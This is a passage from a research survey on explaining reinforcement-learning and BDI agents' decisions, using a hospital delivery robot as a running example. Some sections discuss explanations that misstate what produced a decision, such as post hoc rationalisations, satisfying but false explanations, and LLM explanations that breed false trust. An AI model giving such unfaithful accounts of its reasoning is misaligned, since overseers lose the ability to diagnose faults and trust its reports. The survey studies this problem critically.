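An older method calculates each part's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part alone. In the grid world, this produced an agent that stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The cause was a conflict between two parts, which the totals could not have shown. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the value for gold was calculated as if the agent would still go and collect some. The value for treasure was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure later.

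Decomposition also showed that the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence on the choices an agent made near the landing pad, even though the agent had learned to land a simulated spacecraft safely. Those choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which developers add to guide learning, in this case for low speed and closeness to the pad. A developer who watched only the successful landings would have assumed that the crash penalty mattered more.

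These are case studies by experts, so they don't show that other people can use the explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested whether they can with 124 people, comparing charts of the reward types with saliency maps.

The method's main advantage is that the agent actually chooses by the sum of the values in the chart. Its drawback is that developers have to name the reward types and train the agent with them from the start, so they can't apply the method to an agent that somebody else has already trained. The method began with agents that learn action values, but *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to many agents that learn a policy alongside a value function.

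The chart also can't show the hospital user why the hall is 3 points better on time, because no reward type records that the corridor door needs a badge.

### Following an action's effects

An explanation can mention the badge if it draws on a model of how actions change the world. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the explainer such a model, even though the agent learned without one. Its action influence model adds actions to a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how some variables determine others. If action A affects variable X, the equation F_{X.A} calculates the new value of X from the variables that cause it.

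The researchers draw the graph of causes and effects by hand. During training, the system uses the agent's experience to estimate the equations, usually by simple regression. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, a player builds supply depots and barracks in order to train soldiers and attack. The graph for a simplified version has 9 variables and 4 actions, and the chain for building a supply depot is:

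build a supply depot → more supply depots → more soldiers → more enemy units and buildings destroyed

The variables at the end of a chain stand for rewards, so they serve as the agent's goals. To answer "Why did you do A?", the system follows the chain from A to the goals. If the chain is long, it reports only the first and last links, which give the immediate effect and the final purpose.

A user might ask a "why not" question, such as why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system follows the chains for both actions, uses the equations to estimate the best values of the variables involved, and keeps only what differs. In the example from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has 1 supply depot and the best number is 3, so the explanation is that it needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

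For the hospital robot, a suitable graph would contain the same chain from badge to delivery that Seegebarth's method reads off a planning model.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, with 30 in each of four conditions. Participants watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Those who received explanations could ask why it did or didn't take an action, and saw the answer as text with a diagram. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0. The average scores were:

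| Condition | What participants received | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The clips with a description of the scene | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | Statements that an action is likely to increase a certain variable | 8.97 |
| Causal | Chains from the action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | Chains that also included smaller actions | 10.20 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that saw relevant variables (p = 0.034). Adding detail didn't help, and the detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline. Someone who answered "I don't know" eight times would get 8 points, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips, and even the best group was far from predicting the agent reliably.

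Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. The causal explanations scored significantly higher than the relevant-variable explanations for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, but not for helping people understand. They differed significantly from no explanation only in sufficient detail. Madumal and colleagues measured trust by asking whether the agent seemed predictable, reliable, safe and worthy of confidence, and found no significant difference between the conditions. They suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

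### A good idea or the agent's reason

The prediction scores show that causal chains can help people anticipate what an agent will do, but not that the agent acted for the reasons in the chains. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges this. The equations describe the environment, not the policy, so they can show that an action is sensible but not why the agent chose it. If the StarCraft agent built supply depots out of a habit left over from training, the explanation would still present them as a step towards victory.

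The follow-up replaces the equations with a small decision tree that imitates the agent, and uses the hand-drawn graph to remove variables that have no causal connection to the action. The method also predicts a later action that the current one makes possible, such as "train soldiers to enable an attack". This idea came from 240 explanations of StarCraft agents by 30 people, who often mentioned what the agent would do next. The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did in all six test environments. In one, it was 89% accurate, compared with 70% for the best result with equations. But even when the tree predicts an action correctly, the explanation drawn from it may not match why the agent chose that action.

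In a new study with 90 people and three StarCraft scenarios, the original causal explanations did less well than before:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal with later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the participant | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers. The causal explanations did better than giving no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and even there on only one of the two statistical tests. The new explanations did better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than the causal ones only when participants had to choose actions that would help the agent, which makes sense because a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing for.

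Reward decomposition and action influence models both supply things that a planner has from the start. The reward types provide goals and trade-offs, and the causal graph provides preconditions and effects. A person has to specify both, work that reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. A graph takes less work than a full planning model because the system learns the quantities itself, but the follow-up paper acknowledges that drawing one may become infeasible in larger domains. Saulières describes a method by Yu and colleagues (2023) that also learns the graph from the agent's interactions with its environment. This removes the manual work, but the learned graph is still a model of the environment, so it can't establish that the policy relies on the same causes.

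### What would have changed the choice

A counterfactual explanation avoids the need for a causal graph by describing a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For the hospital robot, it would be "If I had been holding a badge, I would have taken the corridor." Unlike a saliency map, this tells the user what the gripper should have contained. *STACHE* (2025) defines the minimal counterfactual as the state closest to the actual state s₀ in which the policy π picks another action:

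s* = the state s′ with the smallest distance d(s′, s₀) such that π(s′) ≠ π(s₀)

It also reports how far the state can change before the choice changes. If the state included the time the hall takes, the robot without a badge would choose the hall whenever that time was under 8 minutes. These answers are true of the policy because they are derived from it directly. However, they depend on how distance is measured, and they don't explain why the policy's choice changes at that point.

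One can also change the goal and leave the state alone, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. If the robot lost 4 points for passing patients, the hall would be worth 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 and the robot would fetch a badge.

When the state is an image, the closest image that changes the policy's action may make no sense. Saulières shows a counterfactual that an early method generated for the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing. Saulières found only five works that produce counterfactual states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers had applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

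In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate the alternative situation with a world model, a network that learns to predict how actions change the agent's surroundings. The user names the action they expected, and the world model predicts its result. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, works back from that result to the situation the agent should have been in beforehand. For the hospital robot, this would be a picture of the robot at the corridor door with a badge, which users can give it even though they can't retrain it.

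Singh and colleagues tested this on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small game world because the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. The 37 who also saw the generated pictures were significantly more accurate than the 33 who saw only the video and snapshots from it. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agent on layouts that never changed, so the pictures probably looked much like the original layout, and participants could find the fault by comparing the two. An agent trained on more varied layouts could have reached the same result from many different situations, and the method would need a way to select which one to show.

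## Explaining an agent's reasons from a record of its decisions

Suppose the hospital robot sets off through the hall and finds it closed after 2 minutes. It goes back, fetches a badge and takes the corridor, so the parcel arrives after 2 + 2 + 5 + 4 = 13 minutes. The user asks what took so long. The original plan doesn't explain the delay, because the robot abandoned it. A planning model or a policy describes what the robot can do or tends to do, but not what happened on this trip. To answer, the robot needs a record of what it expected, what it found and what it then decided.

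Research on explainable agency aims to build agents that keep such records and answer questions from them. Langley and colleagues have in mind agents that account for a long period of work after it ends, like the military robot in its debriefing. A commander might ask why the robot abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another one. In a minefield, in the ocean or in space, nobody may have been watching, so the robot's report could be the only detailed account. Langley and colleagues expect explaining a long period of work to be far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, which is all a product recommendation system has to do.

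### Four abilities and three elements

The specification assumes that the agent makes its own plans, carries them out and changes them when it has to. It requires four abilities:

- The agent can explain the choices it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one of them.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail, and relate its actions to its goals, inferences and plans.
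- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it responded. On request, it can also suggest what would have been better in hindsight, or say what it would have done in other situations.
- It can express all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities, even if it stores the information in another form.

Langley's specification requires an agent to report the alternatives it actually weighed, which most explanations in XAIP don't do. Model restriction computes a rival plan after the user has asked about it, and the planner may never have considered that plan. To meet the specification, an agent would have to record part of its search, and Fox and colleagues wanted to keep the search out of explanations.

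Langley and colleagues also propose three elements that the agent needs. The first is content that supports explanation. The agent must have terms for the objects and activities in its world, and a way to record the options it faced, the one it selected and the criteria it used. The second is an episodic memory, a store of the agent's particular experiences. It holds the states, actions and values that the agent considered while planning, what happened when it acted, and any anomaly that made it change the plan. Langley and colleagues compare its contents to the reports that the psychologists Newell and Simon collected from people who thought aloud while solving problems. The third is retrieval. The agent has to interpret a question, find the relevant part of its memory and put it into understandable words, asking for clarification if the question is ambiguous.

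The combat agents by Johnson and by van Lent and colleagues had some of these elements, but Langley later noted that they linked actions to objectives without stating why one activity was preferable to another. The 2017 paper describes no working system. Langley and colleagues thought that most of the necessary technology existed and that the difficulty was combining it. They wanted to evaluate the results by having people rate clarity and trust, and by testing more objectively whether someone who has talked to the agent can predict what it will do next.

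*Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* (2024) keeps this conception and separates it from interpretable machine learning. According to the book, interpretable machine learning gives insight into a learned model and its decisions, typically for a machine learning expert. Explainable agency covers a broader range of techniques and audiences, including end users, so studies with human participants are the best way to evaluate it. The difference is one of emphasis, since many of the XRL studies described earlier also tested explanations on people with no training in machine learning.

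### A logged decision

The hospital robot's log for the delayed delivery might contain these two decisions:

| Time | What the robot believed | Options it considered | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | It has no badge. The hall and the badge desk are open. | Corridor at once: impossible without a badge. Hall: 6 minutes. Fetch a badge, then corridor: 9 minutes. | Take the hall, the fastest option. |
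| 10:02 | The hall is closed, although it expected the hall to be open. | Go back, fetch a badge, then corridor: 11 minutes. Wait for the hall to open: time unknown. | Go back for a badge. |

Langley divides explanation into four steps: generating the reasons, storing them, retrieving them and communicating them. The robot does the first two as it makes each decision. When the user asks, "Why did you take the hall?", the robot finds the 10:00 entry, which records that choice. It then picks out what is relevant to the question and answers, "I had no badge for the corridor door, and the hall was quicker than fetching one." If the user asks why the parcel was late, the robot uses the 10:02 entry to answer, "I expected the hall to be open but it was closed, so I went back for a badge."

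The log preserves a belief that turned out to be false, but the robot will have updated its map by the time the user asks. An explainer that reran the planner on the new map would find that the hall was never a possible route, and the decision at 10:00 would look like a mistake. With the log, the robot can show that its choice was sensible given what it believed at the time.

The robot can't answer a question about hindsight from the log alone. To work out that fetching a badge first would have saved 4 minutes, it has to combine its planning model with what it now knows about the hall. The log also contains no reason for rejecting an option that the robot never considered. If the user asks why it didn't wait at the corridor door for someone with a badge, the robot can truthfully say only that it didn't consider this option.

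The robot also can't tell from the log which entries the user needs. Both the missing badge and the opening of the badge desk influenced the choice at 10:00, but the user already knew how long it takes to fetch a badge and was wrong only about the door. Langley advises including no more detail than the question requires. To follow this advice, the robot needs some idea of what the user believes, which is the problem model reconciliation addresses.

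### New goals and social norms

A plan starts from a goal that somebody has already set, but explainable agency also covers why an agent took up or dropped a goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes research on goal-driven autonomy, in which the agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. When the two differ, the ARTUE system looks for a hidden fact that would account for the difference, then decides whether to pursue a new goal. If the hospital robot found the hall closed, for example, it might infer a spill and adopt the goal of alerting the cleaners. In this research, "explanation" mainly means the agent's own account of a surprise, which it uses to choose what to do. That account would also help a supervisor who later asked why the robot had gone looking for a cleaner.

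People's reasons often include social norms as well as goals. Langley gives the example of someone who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and driving on the pavement. Afterwards, the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, which mattered more than traffic laws or politeness. Langley wants agents to be able to defend their conduct in the same way. An agent has normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms."

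Developers of such an agent have to decide how to represent norms. They can write rules that require or forbid certain actions, attach numerical values to outcomes, or do both. The agent also has to handle norms that apply only in some circumstances, norms that conflict, and factors that make a violation more acceptable. If the agent treats every norm as a strict constraint, it can explain only that it had no choice. To explain the drive to the hospital, it has to record how it weighed one norm against another. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, addresses how to build agents that use norms but can also violate them.

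Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable and normative agency will have justified agency without further work, because a norm is just another kind of goal, which the agent can record and report in the same way. Langley stresses that this doesn't follow from the definitions, since norms may call for richer explanations than goals do, or for reasoning that an ordinary planner can't perform. The paper proposes an experiment to test the hypothesis but does not carry it out. Researchers would add the two abilities to an agent separately, then combine them and see whether the agent could give acceptable justifications in a driving simulator.

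Even a successful test would not show that the agent's justification is a good one. Suppose a delivery robot pushed past a patient on crutches because its developers had given punctuality a higher value than courtesy. The robot could report this reason accurately from its log, and the user could understand it but still reject it. The report would be useful, but most people would not call it a justification.

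### Reading reasons off a tree of goals

The most developed explanations of this kind come from BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs (stored facts about the world), desires (states the agent is supposed to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* describes the usual structure. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When a plan's trigger occurs and its condition is true according to the agent's beliefs, the agent adopts the plan as an intention. A step may be an action or a smaller goal with its own plans, so the program forms a tree.

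Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, developed explanations for training simulations, where trainees learn more if they understand why the virtual characters act as they do. According to Sado and colleagues, the agent logs its mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log when someone asks for an explanation. A belief-based explanation of why a boy opened a window would be that he believed someone was outside, and a goal-based one would be that he wanted to see who it was.

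For the hospital robot, the relevant part of the tree offers three ways to get the parcel to the ward:

| Option | Condition | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | The robot holds a badge | 4 minutes |
| Take the hall | The hall is open | 6 minutes |
| Fetch a badge, then take the corridor | The badge desk is open | 9 minutes |

Whenever several options are possible, an agent needs some preference among them, and a complete explanation of its choice has to include that preference. If the robot explained its choice of the hall only by its goal and the condition that made the option possible, it would answer, "I wanted to get the parcel to the ward, and the hall was open." Both statements are true, but they don't explain why the robot chose the hall over the badge desk, which was also open.

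Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, therefore add what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls valuings, which express a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. In their method, published in full in 2021, each option carries a note of its relevant qualities, and the agent has preferences over these qualities. To answer "Why did you do A?", the method takes the goal tree and a list of the actions performed so far. It then works down from the top of the tree:

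1. If the agent never did A, the question doesn't make sense, and the method stops.
2. On reaching A itself, it collects the preconditions of A.
3. At any other point, it continues into the branches in which something happened before A. Other branches can't have influenced A.
4. Where the agent had to choose between options, it collects the condition of the chosen option and the failed conditions of options that weren't available. For each option that was available but not chosen, it adds that the agent preferred the chosen one. It also lists any option that the agent had already tried without success.
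5. It adds the goals above A that show what A was for. It leaves out a goal with several options, because the chosen option already conveys more.

For the decision at 10:00, the method gives the open hall, the missing badge, and the preference for 6 minutes over 9 as reasons. For the later decision to fetch a badge, it also gives the failed attempt to use the hall. The method can add a link to a later action, such as "I needed a badge in order to take the corridor." It can do so only if the first action produces something the second needs and the second never happens without the first. This link is similar to the causal link that planning researchers use, but it comes from the agent's program.

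The calculation is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, and another algorithm turns the result into English. Both the speed and the reasons the robot can give depend on the programmer's tree. If a programmer had written "take the hall" as the only way to reach the ward, the robot would explain its route by saying that the hall was open and would never mention the corridor.

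*Ex-Plan*, a newer paper by Davies and Esfandiari, applies the same idea to questions with an explicit foil, such as "Why did the agent do X rather than Y?" It combines the triggers and conditions in a BDI agent's plans with a trace of what the agent did. If the user asked why the robot took the hall rather than the corridor, the answer from such a method could be that the condition for the corridor was false at that moment. Unlike model restriction, this approach wouldn't have to run a planner again.

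### Why beliefs and desires

The main argument for explaining an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires comes from de Graaf and Malle (2017), and Miller relies on it. People explain one another's intentional actions this way, so they will expect the same from an artificial agent and will find such explanations easier to understand than a decision tree or a list of numbers.

Malle's account of how people explain behaviour includes more than beliefs and desires. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, which applies the account to GOAL, a programming language for BDI agents, sets out three kinds of explanation for an intentional action. Reasons are the beliefs and goals on which someone acted. The causal history of those reasons is where the beliefs and goals came from. Enabling factors, such as a skill, are what made it possible for the action to succeed. Explanations of unintentional events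 cite ordinary causes. If the hospital robot slid into a trolley on a wet floor, no belief or goal would explain the collision, and the robot would have to recognise that it was unintentional. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, list recognising unintentional behaviour among the open problems. Another is that robots perceive the world differently from people, so they may struggle to refer to things in a way users can follow.

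*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that people look for purposes in machines. The researchers showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them about one of the cars. Half of the participants were told that the car was self-driving. Everyone described what the car did, explained its actions in terms of its goal and in terms of what influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained wording about purposes, such as "to let" or "in order to".

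Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and no other feature predicted the ratings as well. Explanations written about self-driving cars seemed just as purposeful as those about ordinary cars and got similar quality ratings.

The results favour purposes less when the explanations are grouped by the instructions their writers received. Explanations of what influenced the car scored as well as explanations of its purpose, and both scored only slightly higher than the suggested changes. The comparison between human and machine drivers is also incomplete, because the researchers varied what they told the writers but asked all the raters about a "self-driving car". The study therefore shows that people describe the two kinds of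 driver alike, but not whether they would judge the same explanation differently for a human driver.

Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people may use such language for convenience, as when they say that a car "doesn't want to start", without believing that the machine has a mind. But some people do seem to credit robots with mental states that the robots lack. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. About 19% attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it, although Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly lack beliefs about other minds. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation.

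This is a problem for de Graaf and Malle's argument. A BDI robot's statement "I believed the hall was open" is accurate if it means that the robot's belief store contained that fact. A user may take it to imply much more, such as that the robot wondered about the hall or would notice if somebody lied about it. The robot in the video gave no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether talk of beliefs makes such misunderstandings more common. Such talk may even reduce them if the robot also says what it doesn't know.

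### Goals or beliefs

If an agent has to keep its answer short, its developers must decide whether it should report a goal or a belief. According to Malle, people can often infer someone's goal from the action and the setting, but beliefs are harder to guess, so a belief tells the listener more. Citing a belief also makes the person who acted look more rational.

*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared three simple rules for explaining the actions of an agent that cooks pancakes. One rule explained an action by the nearest goal above it in the tree, another by the belief that made it possible, and the third by the next goal or action. Thirty people, ten for each rule, rated explanations of the same 11 actions. Explanations by the nearest goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best rule depended on the action, and not in the way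 the researchers had predicted. For some actions, people preferred the explanation that gave the next goal or action. The participants also put together their own explanations from parts of the tree, and these suggested that the explanation of every action needed at least one element besides the nearest goal.

Ten people per rule is too few to show which rule is best, but larger studies also support combinations. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) reports a survey of 468 people about a household robot. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions and rated the usefulness of one explanation for each. Seven explanations gave a belief, seven a goal, seven both, and seven only restated the action. For "The robot prepared a meal", the belief was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated explanations with both a belief and a goal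 the most useful overall. People with a positive attitude to the robot found every type more useful, so a high rating partly reflects the rater's attitude.

Winikoff and colleagues tested whether including valuings improves explanations. In their first study, 109 people read about an academic who could get poor coffee free from a kitchen, better coffee from a colleague's office, or very good coffee from a shop that charges for it. They ranked five explanations of one choice. The two best-ranked kinds both included valuings. One added beliefs to a general valuing, as in "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." The other compared the options, as in "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." Explanations that gave only the goal and the enabling belief, as in Harbers's approach, ranked lower.

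Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different case, a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Participants ranked five explanations, which fell into three groups:

| What the explanation contained | Preference |
|---|---|
| Valuings and beliefs | Highest |
| Valuings, beliefs, desires and links | Middle |
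| Valuings only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Lowest |
| Beliefs and desires | Lowest |

In Winikoff and Sidorenko's statistical model, including valuings in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links reduced them by more than two thirds. The figure for desires is doubtful, because the two explanations that differed only in a desire did not rank significantly differently. The figure for links is also uncertain because, as Winikoff and Sidorenko point out, the only explanation with a link was also the longest. But they note that Harbers and colleagues had also found that people rarely chose links.

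Valuings may have a large effect for a simpler reason than people's interest in the agent's values. The assistant's valuing, that the bus is faster than walking and that speed matters most to the user, is the part of the explanation that compares the bus with an alternative the user had in mind. If Miller is right that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, they would prefer this part whether or not it expressed a value. Future studies could separate these two explanations by testing valuings that don't mention an alternative. The first coffee study included one, "This is the best possible coffee available". It ranked worst when it appeared without any beliefs, except in the group that saw the academic go to the shop, where it was literally true. It did well alongside beliefs such as "I had no money", which rules out one of the alternatives.

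The same consideration helps explain why goals do so badly in another recent study. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a survey of 33 people who read about a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. On a scale from 1 to 5, explaining the action by the robot's overall goal scored 1.59, hardly more than restating the action (1.53). Listing the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88, and giving only the facts that mattered to the decision scored 4.38. In the dishwasher example, the important fact was that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding something.

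The users in these scenarios had given the robot its task, so they already knew the overall goal. The pancake study used the nearest goal instead, which can be more informative: "I wanted to make batter" explains cracking an egg better than "I wanted to make pancakes." Participants in the kitchen survey were also more likely to want an explanation when the action surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3.

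Kaptein's dissertation, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, concludes that individuals prefer different types of explanation, so robots should adapt to them. An earlier paper, *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017), studied the roles of goals and beliefs in a robot's explanations to children and to adults. The best type of explanation may also depend on the purpose of the conversation. In *Changing users' health behaviour intentions*, an on-screen character advised students on managing study stress and referred to the students' own goals and beliefs. The findings suggest that goal-based explanations are needed when a change of behaviour requires a change in what someone wants. But this character was justifying advice, which is a different task from explaining its own actions.

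Most of these studies asked people which explanations they liked or found useful, usually after they had read a short description of an imaginary agent. They didn't test whether people could predict what the agent would do next, a more objective measure that Langley and colleagues suggested in 2017. Explanations also may not always have the intended effect. Kaptein's dissertation found that children may follow a robot's task suggestions more often when the robot doesn't explain them.

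### Agents without a readable program

This approach works only for agents that somebody has programmed in symbols, a restriction Langley accepts. A BDI agent can report its beliefs and goals because a programmer gave it explicit ones, but the learned hospital robot has none. On Langley's view, only the agent's real reasons count as an explanation, so the agent can't rely on an opaque policy learned from a large amount of data. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, likewise want developers to build explainability into agents from the start rather than add it later. This position is consistent, but it excludes many of the agents that people most want explained.

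An agent can keep a useful record without a program made of symbols, so the restriction is narrower than it first appears. If the learned robot used reward decomposition and logged the separate values of each option at 10:00, it could later truthfully report that it chose the hall because the time saved outweighed the disturbance to patients, though it still couldn't mention the badge. Langley also allows numerical evaluations and sees an advantage in them, because they show how an agent handles trade-offs.

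Developers can also combine the two kinds of system in hybrid agents, which Sado and colleagues describe as planning with symbols but reacting quickly to what they sense. A hospital robot could choose its routes with a BDI program and recognise closed doors with a neural network. Users could then learn from its log why it chose a route, but not why the network classified a door as closed. If the network mistook a shadow for a closed door, the robot would report, "I believed the hall was closed," without explaining why it believed this. In Malle's terms, the robot could give its reason but not the causal history of that reason.

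An observer can also describe an opaque agent's intentions from the outside. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle merges, although it could have slowed gently or kept going. If the observer can work out what the car was trying to achieve, people get an explanation in the terms they prefer. But the observer has to infer the car's intention, whereas a BDI agent stores its intention before acting.

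Language models make it easier to question a robot's records in ordinary words, as with the wheelchair-mounted arm by Besch and colleagues. That robot interprets questions without hand-written rules, which covers much of what Langley and colleagues meant by retrieval. But its answers don't explain why it chose one plan over another, and a better language model wouldn't fix this by itself. If the robot doesn't store the options it considered and its reasons for choosing between them, the language model's account of them will be a guess. Agents that plan with a language model may write down such reasons as they go, but whether they act on those reasons is a separate question.

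## Whether an explanation must report what produced the decision

A log records which routes the hospital robot compared before it set off, while checking its chosen route against an alternative plan shows only whether it chose well. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, partly because an explanation can make three different claims about a decision.

Suppose the learned robot has a badge on every morning trip and never in the afternoon. Its network has learned to go by the clock instead of the badge, so it takes the corridor in the morning and the hall in the afternoon. One afternoon it takes the hall, and the user asks why. An explanation could offer:

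- a justification, that the decision is good: "Without a badge, the hall is the best route."
- a history, that this is how the robot reached it: "The robot chose the hall because it had no badge."
- a prediction, that this is how the robot will behave: "Without a badge, the robot takes the hall."

The explanation gives a true justification for the decision but a false account of what produced it. The prediction has been right on every trip so far but will fail on the first morning that nobody hands the robot a badge.

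Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. Researchers often test it through predictions about behaviour, because behaviour is easier to observe than reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from intervening in the system's computation, from behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from the system's outputs alone.

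The main kinds of explanation support the three claims to different degrees:

| Explanation | Justification | History | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plan or model reconciliation | Yes, if the planning model is right | No | Only if the planner reliably finds good plans |
| Log of a BDI agent's decisions | Only by the agent's own beliefs and preferences | Yes, if the agent records its reasons as it decides | Partly |
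| Readable policy that controls the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate | No | Not without further tests | Yes, in situations where it matches the agent |
| Saliency map | No | Only as a hypothesis | Hardly |
| Reward decomposition | Only by the agent's own estimates | Yes, as far as the values it compared | Partly |
| Causal chains for a learned agent | Yes, if the causal graph is right | No | Partly |

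So XAIP mostly offers justifications and explainable agency offers histories. XRL researchers often want histories too, but many of their methods support only predictions.

### Langley's case against rationalisation

According to Langley, if an agent's decision procedure isn't interpretable, designers must choose between accepting "plausible post hoc rationalizations" and insisting on "genuine insights into why the agent took its actions". Langley accepts only genuine insights, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

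The paper doesn't argue for this at length, but its opening suggests a reason. Langley wants agents to convince people that they share people's aims, but a rationalisation shows only that an acceptable reason existed. In one of Langley's examples, a self-driving car swerves into another car and should be able to explain that this was the only way to avoid a jaywalker. If a faulty sensor had made the car swerve and the jaywalker just happened to be there, the same explanation would excuse the swerve, and nobody would look for the fault.

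Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, instead want an agent to give the explanation that a person would most likely have given in its place, and they accept that it may not represent how the agent decided. They argue that people don't always have conscious access to their reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still gain some insight from them. Langley also concedes that people's reports of their own decisions are "seldom perfect".

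They tested this on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 pairs of actions and remarks. The researchers turned these into a grammar that generates a suitable remark for any situation, then trained a neural network to translate game states and actions into such remarks. On three maps, the network produced the right kind of remark 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always giving the most common kind. People also found the remarks more satisfying than the alternatives, which included a robot that only announced its next move.

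"Right" here means that the remark suited the situation as a human player would see it. People supplied the reasons, and Ehsan and colleagues note that learning algorithms don't play Frogger the way people do. Such explanations may be good enough to keep a bystander informed, but Ehsan and colleagues also want explanations to help operators respond to failures, for example by retraining the agent or reporting a bug. An invented reason could easily lead an operator to look for the wrong bug, so Langley has the better argument in that case.

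### Justifying a plan without its history

XAIP researchers mostly avoid this dispute, because they use the planning model to justify a plan and don't claim to report how the planner produced it. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend explaining the algorithm itself only to its developers.

A justification is enough for a user who is deciding whether to accept a plan, but without the history of the decision, the user may not be able to tell whether the planner will choose well again. Suppose one planner chooses the hall after comparing it with fetching a badge, while another stops at the first route it finds, which happens to be the hall. An explanation based only on the model would be the same for both, although the second planner may well choose badly next time.

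Whether such an explanation misleads depends on its wording. "The hall is quicker than fetching a badge" states only what the model supports, whereas "I compared the hall with fetching a badge" means that the agent actually made the comparison. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call an explanation a form of lie if it conveys a model that the system never used to decide. One could also call a minimal explanation a lie by omission, since it may rely on false beliefs the user still holds. The researchers reserve the word "lie" for statements that the agent knows to be false.

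Model reconciliation originally ruled out false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed in 2019 that it can produce satisfying but false explanations when they are no longer tied to the true model.

Users may not notice that an AI's answer is wrong when an explanation supports it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the AI answers that people judged correct were wrong. This share was very high when the explanation gave only the answer's merits, and lowest when it gave both merits and drawbacks.

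### The right move for the wrong reason

Researchers have found a real case much like the invented robot that goes by the clock. In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. If an agent moves its paddle up, the obvious explanation is that the ball is coming in high, which justifies the move but may not be why the agent made it.

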